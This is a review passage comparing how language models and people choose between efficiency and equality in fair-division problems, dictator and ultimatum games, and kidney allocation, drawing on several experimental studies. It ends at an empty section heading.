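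These percentages depend on which problems Herreiner and Puppe wrote. In a problem with six goods, 28 divisions are envy-free and only one is perfectly equal, so even someone choosing at random would pick envy-free divisions more often than equal ones. The economics students in the sample may also care more about efficiency than other people do, in which case the models would differ even more from the general public than from these students. In the bargaining experiments reported in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe also found that comparisons of well-being between people played the dominant role, so the emphasis on equality is not limited to one questionnaire.

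Hosseini and Khanna tried to get the models to choose equality by enlarging the gaps between payoffs in two of the problems. In one of them, the alternatives to an equal 50 each included payoffs of 60, 125 and 20. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 10% of its answers, Claude in 6%, Gemini in 3% and Llama in none. However, the change also increased the shortfall between the equal division's total and the maximum, from 25 units to 55. A chooser who disliked both larger gaps and giving up more of the total might therefore not switch to equality.

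### Using money to even out a division

Money can be split into any amounts, so it can equalize payoffs that whole goods leave unequal. In the seventh problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. If each person receives one good in the obvious way, the payoffs are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings all three to 45, and 55.1% of students did this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%. Claude and Llama never did.

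In this problem, the equal division totals 135, only 5 units below the maximum, and is also the maximin division. Students chose equality far more often here than in the sixth problem, where it lowered the total by 30 units and left everybody worse off than they could have been. At least some students therefore seem to consider how much equality reduces the total. The other common choice, made by 12.7% of students, was to give the money to the third person, who would otherwise envy the first person's good.

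In another problem, the student is one of three recipients. The goods alone can give them payoffs of 44, 36 and 44, and there are 9 units of money left to distribute. Giving the second person eight units makes all three payoffs equal. Some students (18.7%) did this and threw the ninth unit away, but slightly more (21.3%) gave her all nine. No model proposed exactly equal payoffs in this problem.

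In a separate test without human participants, Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four simpler problems with two people, two goods and 50 units of money. In one, both people value the first good at 60 and the second at 40. If each person gets one good, an equal outcome requires giving 15 units to whoever gets the first good and 35 to the other, so that both have 75. Every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, which would leave the two people with 85 and 65. The students who divided health care resources in the earlier study also had to decide whether to equalise resources or results. A model that gives each person 25 units may be trying to treat them equally but equalising the money instead of the totals, yet a measure based on payoffs counts this as tolerating inequality.

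### Writing a division or picking one from a menu

The results look very different when the models don't have to propose a division themselves. For five problems, Hosseini and Khanna replaced the open question with a menu of four or five divisions and asked which was fairest. One problem was their own, and the options for the other four were the students' most common answers.

GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers to every problem. Claude picked it in more than 70% of its answers to every problem except the one with money. In the sixth problem, where GPT-4o had written the equal division once in 100 attempts and Claude had never written it, both models now picked it more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama hardly changed. Gemini picked the equal division in less than 2% of its answers and Llama in less than 1%. In all five problems, Gemini most often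 picked the division with the largest total.

This context effect is very large, at about 80 percentage points in the sixth problem. In that problem, GPT-4o and Claude most often wrote a division that satisfied maximin, but from the menu they picked one that satisfied equality, which gave out 25 fewer units in total and 3 fewer to the worst-off person. The effect there was therefore mostly not a switch between efficiency and equity.

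Hosseini and Khanna then offered only unequal divisions. In one menu, built from the second problem, the most equal option gave payoffs of 45, 45 and 25 and threw a good away. The next gave that good to the first person, for payoffs of 48, 45 and 25. The second option leaves nobody worse off, and the worst-off person gets 25 either way, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the first. GPT-4o picked the first in 89% of answers and the second in 11%. Claude picked the first in 73%. Gemini and Llama mostly picked the option with the largest gap (93% and 73%), in which one person gets 92 and another gets 20. Hosseini and Khanna list these options from the most to the least equal. If the prompt used the same order, a habit of picking the first or last option would produce similar figures. Position can't explain everything, though, because the equal division was the second option in the second problem's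 original menu.

No human group is reported to have chosen from the menus given to GPT-4o and Claude, so there is not enough evidence to say that the models are inconsistent in a way that people are not. The students wrote their own divisions, and the researchers turned the most common ones into options for the models. People may choose equality more often when it is offered as an option, since three payoffs of 45 are much easier to recognise than to construct. The earlier study of medical treatments found that people's trade-offs changed when they had to supply a value instead of choosing. In the sixth problem, a third of the students chose equality. A menu could raise that share to four fifths, almost exactly GPT-4o's level, or leave it at a third, less than half GPT-4o's level, and the existing data are not enough to determine which.

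Showing the models what people had chosen also influenced their answers. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the percentage of students who had chosen each option, the most common choice of Gemini, Llama and Claude changed in two problems. GPT-4o picked the equal division significantly less often in the problem with six goods, where half the students had preferred another option and only 9.3% had chosen the equal one.

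### Changing the chooser's role and instructions

The ninth problem has almost the same values as the sixth, but the person making the decision is now one of the three recipients. Herreiner and Puppe found no significant difference in the students' answers, and so no clear self-serving shift. The share of students choosing the equal division fell from 32.6% to 30.0%, while the share choosing the maximin division, which gives the decision-maker the largest payoff of the three, rose from 28.1% to 34.1%.

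The models' answers changed when they took a recipient's role, but not always in their own favour. In the role corresponding to Person 2 in the table, GPT-4o's most common answer gave that person 20 units, down from 60 when it was an outside planner. Claude's fell from 60 to 40, while Gemini's and Llama's stayed at 40 and 20 respectively. In Person 3's role, Gemini's most common answer for that person rose from 52 units to 97. Hosseini and Khanna describe the results across roles as mixed, with some cases of self-interest and some of self-sacrifice.

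Besides changing the role, the recipient's prompt said that the division should be acceptable to the other participants and would take effect only if everybody agreed. This condition gives decision-makers a reason to offer the others more, regardless of what they themselves consider fair, so a model that gives itself 20 units may be responding to the condition. The students probably read the same condition, because Hosseini and Khanna adapted their prompts from the original instructions. If the students did, the human comparison is still useful.

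A separate test suggests that this kind of wording matters. Hosseini and Khanna stopped asking for the fairest division and asked instead for one "acceptable by all", for the "most desirable" one, or simply for "an allocation". All four models moved towards the division with the largest total. With the last two wordings, each model's most common answer was the efficient division in all three problems that have a single efficient division. This is the clearest shift between efficiency and equity in their data with the payoffs held constant. People might also care less about fairness when nobody has mentioned it, which seems reasonable, but the students were not given these versions.

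Telling a model what to value had much less effect. Hosseini and Khanna gave the models personas that cared about a particular rule. With an equality persona, GPT-4o produced the equal division in about 17% of its answers across four problems, and the other models did so less often. A persona that cared about the total worked far better. Claude produced the efficient division in 99% or 100% of its answers to each problem with that persona.

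### Larger problems and different stories

With only ten handwritten problems, one unusual problem can distort the results. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) instead generated problems at random, with two to ten people and up to five goods per person. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are also 2024 models, on 200 problems for each combination of settings. Most problems had five people and 15 goods. The models had to allocate every good, so they couldn't avoid envy by throwing something away.

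Perfect envy-freeness is often impossible when goods cannot be divided, so Cookson and colleagues mainly used a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good. An allocation meets it if removing a single good from the envied person's bundle would eliminate any envy. They scored how close each allocation came to this standard. Suppose someone values her own bundle at 20 and another person's at 80, including 30 for its best good. Without that good, the other bundle is worth 50 to her, so this pair scores 20/50, or 40%. The allocation gets the score of its worst pair. The welfare score is the total benefit as a percentage of the largest possible total.

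For comparison, they used an algorithm that maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's payoffs. In an invented example with two people, payoffs of 80 and 30 have the larger sum (110 against 100), but payoffs of 50 and 50 have the larger product (2,500 against 2,400), so the algorithm chooses the equal pair. One very low payoff sharply reduces the product. An allocation with the largest product always meets the standard of envy-freeness up to one good.

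| | Welfare score | Envy-freeness up to one good | Full envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 86% | 100% | 67% |

The models achieved only 6 to 8 points more welfare than the algorithm and did far worse on envy. When Cookson and colleagues made some people value everything more highly than others did, it became harder to combine high total welfare with low envy. The algorithm gave up more total welfare to limit envy, while the models kept total welfare high and envy grew.

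This seems to contradict Hosseini and Khanna, whose models often produced envy-free divisions. The number of goods probably explains much of the difference. Cookson and colleagues found that when there were as many goods as people, the models often gave everyone the same number of goods, even when this lowered the total value. The envy score dropped steeply once there were twice as many goods as people. Herreiner and Puppe's problems have three to six goods for two or three people, so in most of them few goods remain after everyone has received one.

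The models did better at avoiding envy in 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. Each person's values on the site add up to 1,000, so nobody can receive most of the goods just because their numbers are larger. Equal totals don't fully explain the improvement, though, because Cookson and colleagues found that the models were less fair on comparable random problems even when everyone's values had the same sum.

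In the same study, Cookson and colleagues tested context directly by keeping the numbers and changing the story. In one version people received objects, in another siblings divided heirlooms after a parent's death, and in a third teams in a company received machines. The scores hardly changed for any of the three models. *Don’t Try This at Home*, an earlier draft by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah that used a different set of random problems, reported one exception, a slight improvement in Claude's and Gemini's envy scores in the siblings' version.

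The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would have divided heirlooms and machines differently. They might not have, because the human evidence described earlier contrasts life-saving resources with other goods, and nobody's life depends on an heirloom or a machine. Each story was also only a line long. The result shows that these models were insensitive to a brief change of story, but it doesn't show that they failed to make a shift that people make.

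### Are these results about values or arithmetic?

The division with the largest total is much easier to find than an equal one. The chooser can give each good to whoever values it most, without comparing bundles. To make everybody equal, the chooser has to compare everyone's whole bundle at once, and changing one bundle changes at least one other. In the sixth problem, only one of the 256 divisions gives everybody the same positive amount. A model that always chose the division that was easiest to find would therefore look as though it valued efficiency.

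The models' own explanations suggest that they often did something like this. According to Hosseini and Khanna, they typically handed out goods one by one to people who valued them highly. In an example from the second problem, GPT-4o says it is looking for a max-min allocation. It gives each person one good, for payoffs of 47, 48 and 20, and has one good left. It then states that Person 1 has the lowest total, although Person 3 does, and gives the last good to Person 1, who values it at 5. The final payoffs are 52, 48 and 20. If GPT-4o had correctly identified the worst-off person, they would have been 47, 48 and 43, one of the two divisions that students chose most often. Judged by the payoffs alone, the model seems not to care about Person 3, yet its stated aim was to help whoever had least. (A model's explanation may not describe how it really reached its answer, but the arithmetic in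 this one is plainly wrong.)

Stronger evidence comes from prompts with a correct answer. Hosseini and Khanna told the models to find the division in which everybody values their bundle equally. GPT-4o found it in 13% of attempts at the second problem, 3% at the problem with six goods and 37% at the one with money. No other model exceeded 12% on any problem. We therefore can't infer that these models lack a preference for equality because they rarely propose it when asked about fairness, since they rarely find it even when the prompt asks for nothing else. This would also explain why GPT-4o and Claude chose equality from a menu, where they only had to check a handful of options.

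Difficulty with the search doesn't explain everything, because Gemini and Llama still avoided the equal division when it was one of the listed options. Cookson and colleagues also asked for envy-freeness up to one good in two ways, once as a standard of fairness for allocating goods and once as a purely mathematical condition that mentioned neither fairness nor goods. The calculation is the same in both. With the first wording, the envy scores of all three models still fell as the conflict with the total became sharper. With the second, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed stable, and only Claude continued to favour the total. So at least for GPT-4o and Gemini, something about being asked to allocate goods shifts the answer towards efficiency, even when the prompt specifies a different aim.

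Some of the high welfare scores may come from the form of the reply, so we should be careful about treating them as evidence that the models value welfare. Cookson and colleagues told the models to return only the allocation, without any reasoning, which left little opportunity to check a first guess. When Hosseini and Khanna required an immediate answer in a fixed format, several models gave goods to the highest bidder more often. A better design would first measure whether a model can find each kind of division, and then test which kind it chooses on problems it can solve.

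### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, a newer type that works through a problem at length before answering, should make fewer of these mistakes. Cookson and colleagues left o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, out of their draft because it would have cost too much to run. No one appears to have published a rerun of the ten problems on reasoning models.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It used answers from 150 people who imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items. Each person saw their own share and either said whether it was acceptable or chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair. They put the same questions to models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra. The study compares how people and models respond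 to the same change in the question, but it doesn't measure switching between efficiency and equity, because respondents judge their own share instead of dividing goods as a planner would.

| | Judged fair when asked if acceptable | Judged fair when offered a swap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% | −42 points |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% | −37 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% | +21 points |
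| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% | −2 points |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% | −4 points |

People are more tolerant when asked only whether their share is acceptable than when offered a swap, perhaps because the offer reminds them to compare shares. Phi-4-14B, a small model, comes close to reproducing this shift. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra barely shift, and DeepSeek-R1 shifts in the opposite direction. This is partly because the advanced reasoning models accept almost all envy-free shares and reject almost all others, so the offer of a swap gives them little reason to answer differently.

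Better reasoning did not make the models more like people overall. GPT-5.6-Terra matched the corresponding person's answer 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4-14B. All the models also favored larger totals more than people did. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, the models made it in more than 80% of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, although a substantial fraction of people did. This suggests that arithmetic ability is not the only difference between models and people, since the models that calculate best did not resemble people most in this task.

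Han and colleagues also changed the story, replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees and the treasure with a reward or disaster relief. With few exceptions, the models' judgments did not shift systematically in either direction. The researchers gave these variations only to the models, so the human answers all come from the pirate version.

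## Dictator games and the price of giving

In most of the division problems, the chooser received nothing and had to search for a good division. In a dictator game, one person decides how to split money with a passive recipient. The arithmetic is easy, but whatever the recipient gets comes out of the dictator's share, so self-interest competes with efficiency and equity.

Suppose a dictator has $60. If she gives $20, the payoffs are $40 and $20, and if she gives $30, they are $30 each. The total is $60 either way, because each dollar the recipient gets costs her one dollar. Somebody who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one split to another. An even split therefore suggests that the dictator is not purely selfish, but it doesn't show how much of the total she would give up for equality.

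### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002) got round this problem by varying the price of giving, which is the amount the dictator gives up for the recipient to get one unit. Prices ranged from 0.25 to 3, according to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022). At a price of 0.25, the recipient gets four units for each unit the dictator gives up, while at a price of 3, the dictator gives up three units for the recipient to get one.

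If the dictator starts with m units and the price of giving is p, her payoff x and the recipient's payoff y satisfy x + py = m. If the payoffs are equal, each is m/(1 + p). When m = 60, the three motives lead to the following divisions, with the dictator's payoff first.

| Price of giving | Self-interest | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60, 0 | 48, 48 | 0, 240 |
| 1 | 60, 0 | 30, 30 | Any split |
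| 3 | 60, 0 | 15, 15 | 60, 0 |

As the price of giving rises, an equality chooser gives up more of her own money (12 units, then 30, then 45) to keep the payoffs equal. An efficiency chooser gives up everything when the price is low and nothing when it is high. A researcher can therefore tell the two apart by whether the amount given up rises or falls with the price. Testing a single price isn't enough, because at a price of 3 the efficiency chooser keeps everything, just as a selfish chooser would.

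In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 6.2% of dictators gave only when the price of giving was below 1, as someone who cared only about the total payoff would. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) later gave each participant many more budgets and could therefore estimate each person's preferences separately.

Varying the price of giving does not separate equality from maximin, because with two people and a continuous range of splits, the equal split always gives the worst-off person the most.

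### Charness and Rabin's two-option games

Charness and Rabin (2002) offered only two divisions at a time, but some of their pairs distinguish equality from efficiency. In one, Person B chooses between 400 for each player and 750 for Person A with 400 for herself. B's payoff and the lowest payoff are both 400 either way, so neither self-interest nor maximin favours either option. Equality favours the first option and efficiency the second.

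In another pair, B chooses between 400 each and an option that gives A 750 and B 375. B now has to give up 25 to raise A's payoff by 350. Self-interest, equality and maximin all favour the first option, and only efficiency favours the second.

In some of the games, A moves first and can either take a fixed pair of payoffs or leave the decision to B. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) reprints the human results for 20 of these games. Several give B the same two options but vary what A gives up by letting B decide. The table lists A's payoff first.

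| B's options | What A passed up | Share of B players choosing the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 or 750, 400 | 750, 0 | 94% |
| 400, 400 or 750, 400 | 550, 550 | 67% |
| 400, 400 or 750, 375 | 725, 0 | 38% |
| 400, 400 or 750, 375 | 550, 550 | 7% in one session, 18% in another |

This is a human context effect in the strict sense, because B's options do not change. The effect is large, at 27 points for the first pair and 20 points or more for the second. B players seem to respond to what A's move did to them. If A turned down a split of 750 for A and nothing for B, A did B a favour. If A turned down 550 for each of them, A put B's 550 at risk for a chance at 750. The context here is the other player's conduct, which a planner dividing kidneys does not have to consider.

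### How models play the plain game

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had four models play a dictator game with $100 and compared their choices with existing human data. The models were GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each made the decision 100 times, without a persona. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave significantly more than people did, and GPT-4o consistently gave $50.

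An even split suggests a taste for equality, but it could also reflect a tendency to pick the middle of the range, since $50 is halfway between $0 and $100. Wang and colleagues' other games make the second explanation hard to dismiss. DeepSeek consistently contributed half of its money in a public goods game, where contributions go into a shared pot. In the bomb risk game, players choose how many of 100 boxes to open and lose everything if one contains a bomb. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50. That choice affects nobody else, so fairness can't explain it. Varying the price of giving would help distinguish the two explanations, because an equal division requires the dictator to give up 20% of her money at a price of 0.25 and 75% at a price of 3.

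Qwen also gave more than people in the dictator game but contributed less than people in the public goods game. Contributions in a public goods game normally raise the group's total, while giving in the dictator game did not, so we would not expect this pattern if a general concern for efficiency had produced Qwen's gifts.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models 14 personas, varying gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and compared each with the baseline across five decisions in four games. About 36% of the comparisons showed a significant change. Occupations produced significant changes more often (48%) than the other characteristics (26%). In a separate condition, they replaced the open question with a menu of 21 amounts covering the same range, and answers changed significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and decision. The available payoffs were practically the same,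 so at least some of these shifts are artefacts of the answer format.

These percentages show how often differences were significant, not how large they were. This matters for models whose answers hardly vary, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Averaged over the five decisions and scaled to the range of possible answers, the standard deviation was 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.23 for people. If a model gives $50 on every run, even a move to $48 would count as a significant change.

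A study led by Petr Parshakov at the Higher School of Economics in Perm, Russia, tested ten models from the US, China and Russia, including GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek and GigaChat. It was published in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*. According to the Russian news site Rambler, the models gave 41–68% more than people when they could only give. People usually give about 28–30% of the money in this game. If the comparison group did too, the models gave between 40% and 50%, so "more altruistic than people" would here mean splitting the money more evenly. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama were closest to people, and GPT-4-mini and Qwen gave the most.

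The Perm researchers also found that the models gave more when their explanations used words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", and less when they used terms such as "rationality" and "maximum for myself". Parshakov warns against inferring from this that the models are inwardly altruistic, since they may be reproducing arguments and choices that occur together in their training text.

Models differ in how generous they are. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) also tested ten models in the dictator game and the ultimatum game (in which the recipient can refuse the offer). Four were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous. The other four were more generous than people at some stakes and less generous at others.

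Asking a model to behave like a person may not make its choices more like people's. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol asked models to estimate people's choices instead of making their own. GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. Polachek and colleagues found that asking for "human-like" decisions generally made models more generous in the ultimatum game. If a model overestimates people's altruism, telling it to imitate them will move its choices further from theirs.

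### When the dictator can also take

List (2007) and Bardsley (2008) let some dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. People gave less when they could take, although all the original giving options were still available. Each dollar taken moves from the recipient to the dictator, so the total and the equal division stay the same. Someone who always divided the money equally would therefore not change their choice. The taking option produces a context effect, but it shifts choices between equity and self-interest and doesn't involve efficiency.

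The Perm study also included this version. According to Rambler, the models took money 29% less often than people did, and took less when they did. The models also gave more in the plain game, so they look more generous than people in both games. But both results compare models with people within a single game, so neither shows how much behavior shifted between the games.

Models that take less often and in smaller amounts than people could still change their average transfer between the two games by the same amount as people do. To check this, we would need the average transfer in both games, for people and models with the same starting money.

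A language model could change its giving as much as people do simply because it tends to choose the middle option. If a dictator can give anything from $0 to $10, the middle is $5. If she can also take up to $10, the range runs from −$10 to $10, and the middle is $0. A model that always picked the midpoint would give $5 in the first game and nothing in the second, so it would appear to respond to the moral situation as people do.

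### When the recipient can refuse

Many experiments use the ultimatum game to measure generosity. The proposer offers a split, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. People offer slightly more than 40% on average, compared with 28–30% in the dictator game, presumably in part because they fear refusal. Polachek and colleagues found that only five of their ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five did not reproduce the increase seen in people, however generous their offers were.

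Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, show that a model's average offer can differ greatly from its offers under particular conditions. They tested six models, most of them small enough to run on a laptop, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 44%, which looks human. Araujo and Uhlig also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. Their regression gives these offers for Llama 3.3 70B at $10.

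| | Against an AI | Against a person |
|---|---|---|
| Playing on its own behalf | 102% | 80% |
| Advising a person | 10% | 25% |

(The figure above 100% comes from fitting a straight line and means that the model gave away almost everything.) The overall average is close to the human average, but none of the four offers is. The amount of money was the same in all four cases, so the context, namely whose money the model was handling, had a very large effect. This difference is morally relevant, because an adviser who gave away all of a client's money would be a bad adviser, whereas it isn't obvious what an AI would do with $10.

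The amount at stake also changed the offers, in different directions for different models. Each tenfold increase in the amount lowered the average offer by about 13 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 5 points for the DeepSeek model, and raised it by about 6 points for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change with the amount.

An offer in this game is a poor measure of concern for the other player. In the Chicago version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the very generous offers come from post-training that over-corrects for politeness. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they conclude that these offers reflect the risk that the other player will refuse. Offering 70% to avoid a refusal is still strategic, although it is an odd strategy, since people already tend to accept half.

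The same problem affects estimates of social preferences from ultimatum offers. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted two numbers to each model's behaviour, one for guilt at having more than the other player and one for envy at having less. The guilt estimates generally followed the human ones, while the envy estimates, which come from refusals of unfair splits, generally did not. But the guilt estimates depend on how much proposers offered beyond what was needed to avoid refusal, so a model that overestimates the risk of refusal will get a higher guilt estimate.

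### What models do when the total can change

Charness and Rabin's two-option games give a first indication of how models choose between efficiency and equality at their own expense. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses the term *Homo silicus* for a language model used as an experimental subject. In later tests, four models played each dictator game 100 times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards efficiency, and Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish. The plain dictator game could not have revealed this difference, because a player who cares only about efficiency has no preferred split in that game.

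Wang and colleagues also varied the price of giving directly, by changing the exchange rate between points and money from round to round. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player. They scored the choices for consistency, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all 25. GPT-4o scored 0.994, DeepSeek 0.999, Qwen 0.994 and Llama 0.968, while average human scores in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. When the researchers put all 25 decisions in one prompt, Qwen's score fell to 0.889 and Llama's to 0.756.

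A dictator who keeps everything in every round and one who always equalises the payoffs both score 1, so a high score doesn't show which preferences a model has. The scores still suggest that the larger models' choices are orderly enough for researchers to estimate preference weights from them.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, made such estimates for three models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They used 15 sets of one-off choices, including budgets of the kind that Andreoni and Miller and Fisman and colleagues used. Some of the choices also involved an environmental benefit. Leaving that part out, their formula for the value of an outcome is

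value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff] − e × gap

where the gap is the difference between the two payoffs. The weight m is for money, a is the share of that weight that goes to the other player's payoff, and e is the weight on equality.

Without a persona, all three models had an a of about 0.5 and an e close to zero. With those values, the formula reduces to m/2 times the total, which rewards only efficiency. The estimates are also evidence against maximin, although the formula has no separate term for it. With two people, the smaller payoff equals half the total minus half the gap, so a maximin chooser would have an a of 0.5 and an e half as large as m. Only 6.2% of Andreoni and Miller's participants fitted the pure efficiency pattern, but the comparison is loose because the human figure counts individuals of one exact type and the models' figures are average weights.

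The formula also shows why even splits in the plain game are weak evidence of a concern for equality. When a is 0.5 and the price is 1, every split has the same total, so any positive e makes the even split the best choice. At a price of 0.25, e has to exceed 30% of m before the dictator stops at equal payoffs instead of giving more. A model could therefore split money evenly on every run of the plain game but abandon equality as soon as it lowered the total payoff.

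Abels and colleagues then had the same models play three games with a partner that followed a scripted rule. In all three, *a* fell to nearly zero and the weight on equality stayed close to zero, so the models appeared to care almost only about their own money.

One of these was a public goods game, closely related to the price-of-giving task. Each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players combined. If a token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, for example, the contributor gives up 0.6 to give the partner 0.8, so the price of giving is 0.75. Environmental effects aside, an efficiency chooser would contribute everything. Muse and Qwen mostly protected their own earnings and left the partner with little, even in the final round, when there was no later round to plan for. Gemma did so to a lesser extent.

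The models chose as if they valued both players equally in one-off allocation tasks, but as if they valued only themselves in a game. Abels and colleagues say that human experiments have supported a link between the two kinds of behaviour, but they tested no people. The prompt also disclosed the partner's rule, and people might be less generous to a partner they knew was following a script. Even so, we can't safely use the weights from a dictator game to predict how the same model will behave in another setting.

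The models could follow explicit instructions about equality. When personas cared only about closing the gap, the estimated e was 0.98 in the games and nearly 1 in the one-off choices, out of a maximum of 1. Hosseini and Khanna's equality persona had much less effect on the older models, perhaps because those models had to construct the equal division themselves. Moderate instructions worked less well. Personas meant to place weights of one third and one half on money ended up with almost the same weight in the games, 0.47 and 0.48.

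### Agents fitted to human choices

Manning and Horton asked whether instructions of this kind could make a model predict people's choices. They first had GPT-4o play six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games 1,000 times each, without special instructions. They measured the error in each game as the difference between the share of people and the share of model runs that chose the option called "Left". The average error was 0.42, where 1 is the worst possible. People were divided in most games, while GPT-4o strongly favoured "Right" in nearly all of them.

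They then wrote a prompt that gave the model weights for efficiency, self-interest and inequality, each from 1 to 10. A group of three agents, each with its own weights, represented the human sample. An optimisation program tried 20 groups and kept the one whose choices were closest to the humans'. The agents in that group had the following weights.

| | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequality aversion |
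|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

This group had an average error of 0.20. Agent 3 is almost purely self-interested, but the other two are hard to interpret. Agent 1 is set to care strongly about everything and Agent 2 about very little, so the numbers are better understood as settings that happened to work than as measurements of three types of person.

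Manning and Horton next gave the same agents the 20 games in which A moves first. With the weights, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for A's decisions and from 0.29 to 0.15 for B's. In 31 of the 40 decisions, the agents' choices were closer to people's than plain GPT-4o's were.

GPT-4o's training data probably included Charness and Rabin's results, so the researchers also wrote eight new games for three players. They fixed the agents and preregistered the design before recruiting 494 people. In one game, the chooser could take $1.00 and give the other two players $0.75 each, or take $0.50 and give them $1.00 each. The agents' average error was 0.206, compared with 0.259 for GPT-4o without weights. As a control, the researchers fitted agents that differed in their liking for the television series *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. Those agents did no better than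 plain GPT-4o even in the games used to fit them, and their error in the new games was 0.264.

The control makes it unlikely that just any three adjustable numbers would have worked, but the improvement in the new games was modest, at about a fifth. People were fairly evenly divided in seven of the eight new games and unanimous in the other. If the human shares in those seven games were all within 15 points of half, predicting 50% in all eight games would give an average error of at most 0.19, slightly better than the fitted agents. The weights may have helped partly by making GPT-4o less one-sided.

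GPT-4o's one-sided choices may reflect a bias towards whichever option came second rather than a preference for benefiting others. In the three-player example, both options total $2.50. The second leaves the chooser worse off, widens the gap between payoffs and lowers the smallest one. Its only advantage is that the other two players get more. GPT-4o still favoured the second option in nearly all of the new games, just as it had favoured "Right" in the old ones.

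The transfer to new games also shows little about GPT-4o's own preferences, because the researchers supplied the weights. It does not establish that the agents switch where people do, either. When B chose between 400 each and a division of 750 and 400, 94% of people took the larger total in one context and 67% in the other. An agent group that took it 80% of the time in both contexts would have errors of 14 and 13 points, both below the agents' average error of 15 points for B's decisions. A group that did not shift between contexts could therefore have passed this test.

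## Choosing patients for scarce treatment

A kidney can only go to one patient, unlike the money in a dictator game, which can be divided into any two amounts. If two patients need the kidney, the only way to treat them equally is to give them an equal chance of getting it, such as by tossing a coin. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, took choices of this kind that people had made in earlier studies and gave them to nine models from 2024 and 2025. Those people had no specified medical training, according to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article about the research, so the comparison is with the public's intuitions, not doctors' practice.

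### Fourteen pairs of patients

The main experiment uses 14 pairs of patients that McElfresh and colleagues wrote for a 2021 study of indecision. The patients vary in age (18, 32, 55 or 90), number of child dependents (up to two) and drinks per day before diagnosis (up to two). The researchers told the models that the transplant almost always succeeds and that the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. Each model answered all 14 questions in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times at temperature 1.

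In nine of the pairs, the patients differ in only one attribute. Most people choose the younger patient and the lighter drinker, and so do the models. Most people also favour the patient with more dependents, as do GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models when nothing else differs. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead chooses the patient with fewer dependents in 65%, 82% and 92% of its runs in the three pairs that isolate this attribute.

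The other five pairs vary two or three attributes at once. The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro because the figures published for it contradict the paper's description of the models' choices.

| Patient A | Patient B | Choices of the other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 90, no drinks | 32, two drinks a day | B in every run |
| 32, two dependents | 55, no dependents | A in at least 98% of runs |
| 32, two dependents | 18, no dependents | Six models mostly B, two mostly A |
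| 32, one dependent, one drink | 32, two dependents, two drinks | Five models mostly B, three mostly A |
| 55, two dependents, two drinks | 18, no dependents, no drinks | B in at least 93% of runs |

In the third and fourth pairs, more dependents count in favour of one patient, and youth or lighter drinking counts in favour of the other. The models disagree on both pairs, so whichever patient most people prefer, at least two models choose the other in the third pair and at least three do in the fourth.

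### Which attribute comes first

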